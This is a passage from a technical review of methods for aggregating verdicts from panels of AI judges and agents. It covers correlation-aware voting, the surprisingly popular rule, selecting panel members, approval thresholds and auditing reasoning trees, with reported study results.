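and the rule returns yes if the score is at least zero. Here aⱼ and bⱼₖ are the amounts by which hⱼ and Wⱼₖ change when the correct answer is yes instead of no, and b is a constant.

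If each pair of judges has the same coupling strength whichever answer is correct, every bⱼₖ is zero and the rule is again a weighted vote, but its weights now allow for overlap. Each member of the identical pair would get a weight of 0.31, half that of an independent voter with the same accuracy.

If the correlation between judges' votes depends on the correct answer, agreement is itself evidence. Suppose judges vote independently and at random on bad summaries, with yes and no equally likely, but always vote alike on good ones, half the time all yes and half the time all no. A single vote then carries no information, but a large panel that votes unanimously is almost certainly looking at a good summary, even if every vote is no. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a milder version of this case, a rule that assumes independence can do no better than guessing the more common answer.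 The error rate of a rule that includes terms for pairs of judges tends to zero as judges are added.

They also construct a case with three judges in which assuming independence reverses the verdict. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually differs from them. When judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the true probability that the answer is yes is 3.8%. A calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even when it uses each judge's exact error rates. The case is rather contrived, since judges 1 and 3 vote yes on over 90% of the items whose answer is no, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Across all combinations, the rule that correctly accounts for correlation is right 86% of the time, and the rule that assumes independence is right 84% of the time.

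The differences were much larger in tests with ten real judges, including three Claude models, three Llama models and two from DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted each weighted rule to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using the answer key.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
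|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Pair terms, same for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Pair terms, different for each answer | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Pair terms raised the accuracy of the independent weighted vote by 6.4 to 9.8 points, far more than Kohli gained from correlation-based weights, which lowered accuracy on one of four datasets. The two studies used different judges, tasks and methods, so it is unclear which result is more typical. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, so the pair terms may partly make up for weak judges that a developer could have dropped. On the summaries, about half of which were accurate, the plain vote was hardly better than guessing. The judges probably leaned towards one verdict, and the independent weights corrected much of that.

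A model with pair terms needs many more items than one without. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the model has 45 coupling strengths to estimate, or 90 if each pair has a different one for each answer. On the summaries, where only 1,000 items were available, the more detailed version had no advantage.

The fitted couplings also show which judges overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks. Models from the same company were generally more strongly coupled than models from different companies, but the two DeepSeek models were an exception on summaries. The judges were nearly independent on bad summaries and strongly coupled on good ones, a difference that a single correlation for each pair would hide. On toxicity, the strength of the coupling depended little on the correct answer.

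### Answers that are more popular than expected

Another approach asks voters what they think others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew Philadelphia is a large historic city. Those who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered.

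The "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. If people predict on average that 75% will say "yes" and only 60% do, the rule selects "no", even though "yes" has the majority. The rule can be applied to a single question and needs no record of past accuracy, but every voter has to give a prediction as well as an answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits. Confidence was less useful, because people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally sure. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

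Most people guessed low on the art prices because everyone knows that works worth over $30,000 are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a high price, here from 50% to about 25%. The rule cannot help if the evidence available to everyone is misleading.

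Ai and colleagues adapt the surprisingly popular rule to AI models without asking the models to predict each other's answers. They estimate from many past questions how likely one model is to give an answer when another gives the same or a different one, and they use these rates as the predictions. They prove that this version never gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than plain voting does.

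They attribute this to AI models having weaker systematic biases than people, which is hard to reconcile with how often models share wrong answers. The result may have more to do with what the predictions contain. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can predict that the majority will get that particular question wrong, whereas an agreement rate averaged over thousands of questions doesn't show which ones are misleading. The proof also assumes that models err independently and do at least as well as guessing, which leaves little room for misleading questions.

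Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverted version of the rule and two methods that estimate accuracies from the models' agreement and use them as weights. They report that these methods beat majority voting on MMLU, on a set of preference judgments and on data from a maternal health programme. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that estimating the agreement rates takes many questions and that differences in question difficulty can distort them. If two models agree mainly because many questions are easy, their agreement reveals little about the hard ones.

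### Choosing members by the information they add

Correlation also affects which models belong on a panel in the first place. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. With correlated errors this can fail. Suppose a developer can afford three of these four models for yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Information alone (bits) | Information added to A (bits) |
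|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.278 | – |
| Copy of A | 0.80 | 0.278 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.123 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.119 | 0.077 |

The three most accurate models are A, its copy and B. Their majority vote always matches A's answer, so it is right 80% of the time. If A, B and C err independently, their majority vote is right 84.5% of the time.

Turkmen and colleagues choose members one at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. If models are equally error-prone on both kinds of question, the information that a model adds to a panel is

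information about the correct answer
− overlap between its answers and the panel's
+ overlap between its errors and the panel's.

For the copy of A, this is 0.278 − 1 + 0.722 = 0. Models that share errors also give similar answers, which increases the overlap that the formula subtracts. The last term corrects for the part of this overlap that comes from errors, so it has a plus sign even though shared errors usually make a panel worse. A method that only penalizes similar answers would omit this term and could rank the models incorrectly.

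On one medical question in Turkmen and colleagues' data, a panel of the strongest models, mostly versions of GPT with an average accuracy of 81%, chose the wrong answer, while a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% got it right. They report that their method beat choosing models by accuracy on medical questions, MMLU and film reviews, with the same number of model calls. The method needs a sample of questions with known answers. Adding members one at a time can also miss the best panel, because two models may be useful only in combination.

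### Choosing how many approvals to require

When a panel approves or rejects work, the two kinds of mistake often have different costs. Approving faulty code may be much worse than sending good code back for another review. Li and Hai therefore let the number of approvals required vary and measure the loss as

share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items approved.

The factor κ is the loss from a wrong approval divided by the loss from a wrong rejection, multiplied by the ratio of bad to good items.

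Suppose five judges each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and κ is 4. The table compares independent judges with judges whose latent correlation r is 0.6 on both good and bad items.

| Approvals required | Good rejected, independent | Bad approved, independent | Loss, independent | Good rejected, r = 0.6 | Bad approved, r = 0.6 | Loss, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.47 | 16.0% | 21.2% | 1.01 |
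| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.33 | 26.7% | 12.3% | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 45.0% | 5.4% | 0.67 |

A panel of independent judges does best when it requires four approvals, while a correlated panel does best when it requires all five. Correlated judges often approve the same bad items, so a fourth approval adds less protection. They also approve the same good items more often, so requiring unanimity rejects fewer good items. With a simple majority, the correlated panel does no better than rejecting everything, which has a loss of 1.

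Li and Hai measured how much this matters in practice, using the same 174,384 votes from their test of the one-factor model. Of the 28 models, 20 were open-weight and eight ran on companies' services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models gave one-word verdicts on 400 claims, 400 mathematical solutions, 357 programs and 400 answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Half of the mathematical solutions contained a planted error, and 157 of the programs had an alteration that made them fail a test. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7.

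Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The median for repeated verdicts from the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote over three such verdicts reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made their verdicts especially repetitive. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family were more correlated on bad items.

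They then used half of the items to choose the number of approvals for each panel and measured the loss on the other half, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4.

| How the number of approvals was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest predicted loss, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, with correlations | 50.77 |

Taking costs into account lowered the loss by 7.75, even when independence was falsely assumed. Modelling the correlations lowered it by another 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). The two models of the panel gave different thresholds in 41% of cases, but many of these differences had little effect on the loss.

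The size of the total gain depends on the error weights that Li and Hai chose to test. A simple majority works poorly when one type of error counts four times as much as the other, and better when both count equally and the judges favor neither answer. The gain is also measured against majority voting rather than the best single judge.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than a smaller number of approvals. If judges are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, they will sometimes all approve a bad item together. In one of Li and Hai's calculations with nine judges, eight approvals are stronger evidence than nine. A rule that requires a minimum number of approvals can't accept an item with eight approvals and reject one with nine.

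### Comparing the reasoning

A correct answer that few agents give can still have the better argument behind it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a method for finding such answers. It divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, which branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each branching point, a separate auditor model compares the next few steps on every branch and chooses the branch with the best-supported reasoning. The chosen path leads to the final answer.

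If five agents set up an equation the same way and three of them make the same mistake in solving it, the auditor only has to compare the steps where they differ. The three identical mistakes appear as one branch instead of three votes. The auditor can still see how many agents took each branch, so Yang and colleagues trained it on examples in which the correct branch was sometimes the less popular one.

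Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote over the same agents' answers. Asking a model to judge the complete solutions was no better than voting in three of the four systems. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor found the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems.

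Some of this gain may come from adding another capable solver. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor with known answers, and it can solve the problem itself when the remaining branches end in different answers. The agents had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger agents might leave fewer mistakes for an auditor to catch.

A model that reads the agents' reasoning can also produce an answer that no agent gave, so the 1−β ceiling does not apply to it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that such a model sometimes corrected unanimous wrong answers by combining correct steps from different attempts, and that it changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

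### Answers rescued and spoiled

Any method that can override a majority will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count these cases separately:

change in accuracy = (answers rescued − answers spoiled) / number of questions.

If a method overrides the vote on 10 of 100 questions, correcting five wrong answers and replacing two right answers with wrong ones, accuracy rises by three percentage points. The other three overrides replace one wrong answer with another.

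Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses in only 43% of cases, so any method that only chooses among the responses would fail in the other 57%.

They then obtained eight more answers and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer, testing thresholds from five to eight. More reasoning from the same model hardly ever led to an override. When the original vote was wrong, the new answers usually didn't agree on any alternative.

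Having the model write programs and running them was more useful. Requiring five of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and changed 0.67 from right to wrong. Requiring six corrected slightly fewer, 2.59, and changed none from right to wrong. A program can avoid arithmetic slips but still solve the wrong problem. Ma and Zhang did not test whether running the code caused the improvement.

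Requiring more agreement did not always make overrides more reliable. When the extra answers came from a more accurate model, 84% of overrides corrected a wrong answer if seven of the eight had to agree, but only 54% did if all eight had to. The unanimous overrides involved just five different questions, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

When five answers had to agree, the more accurate model rescued 9.04 answers per 100, the most of any method. But a developer with access to that model could use it alone. When the weakest of the three models supplied the original vote, a simple vote over the stronger model's eight answers was more accurate than the combined method at every threshold, and it did not require the weaker model's 16 responses.
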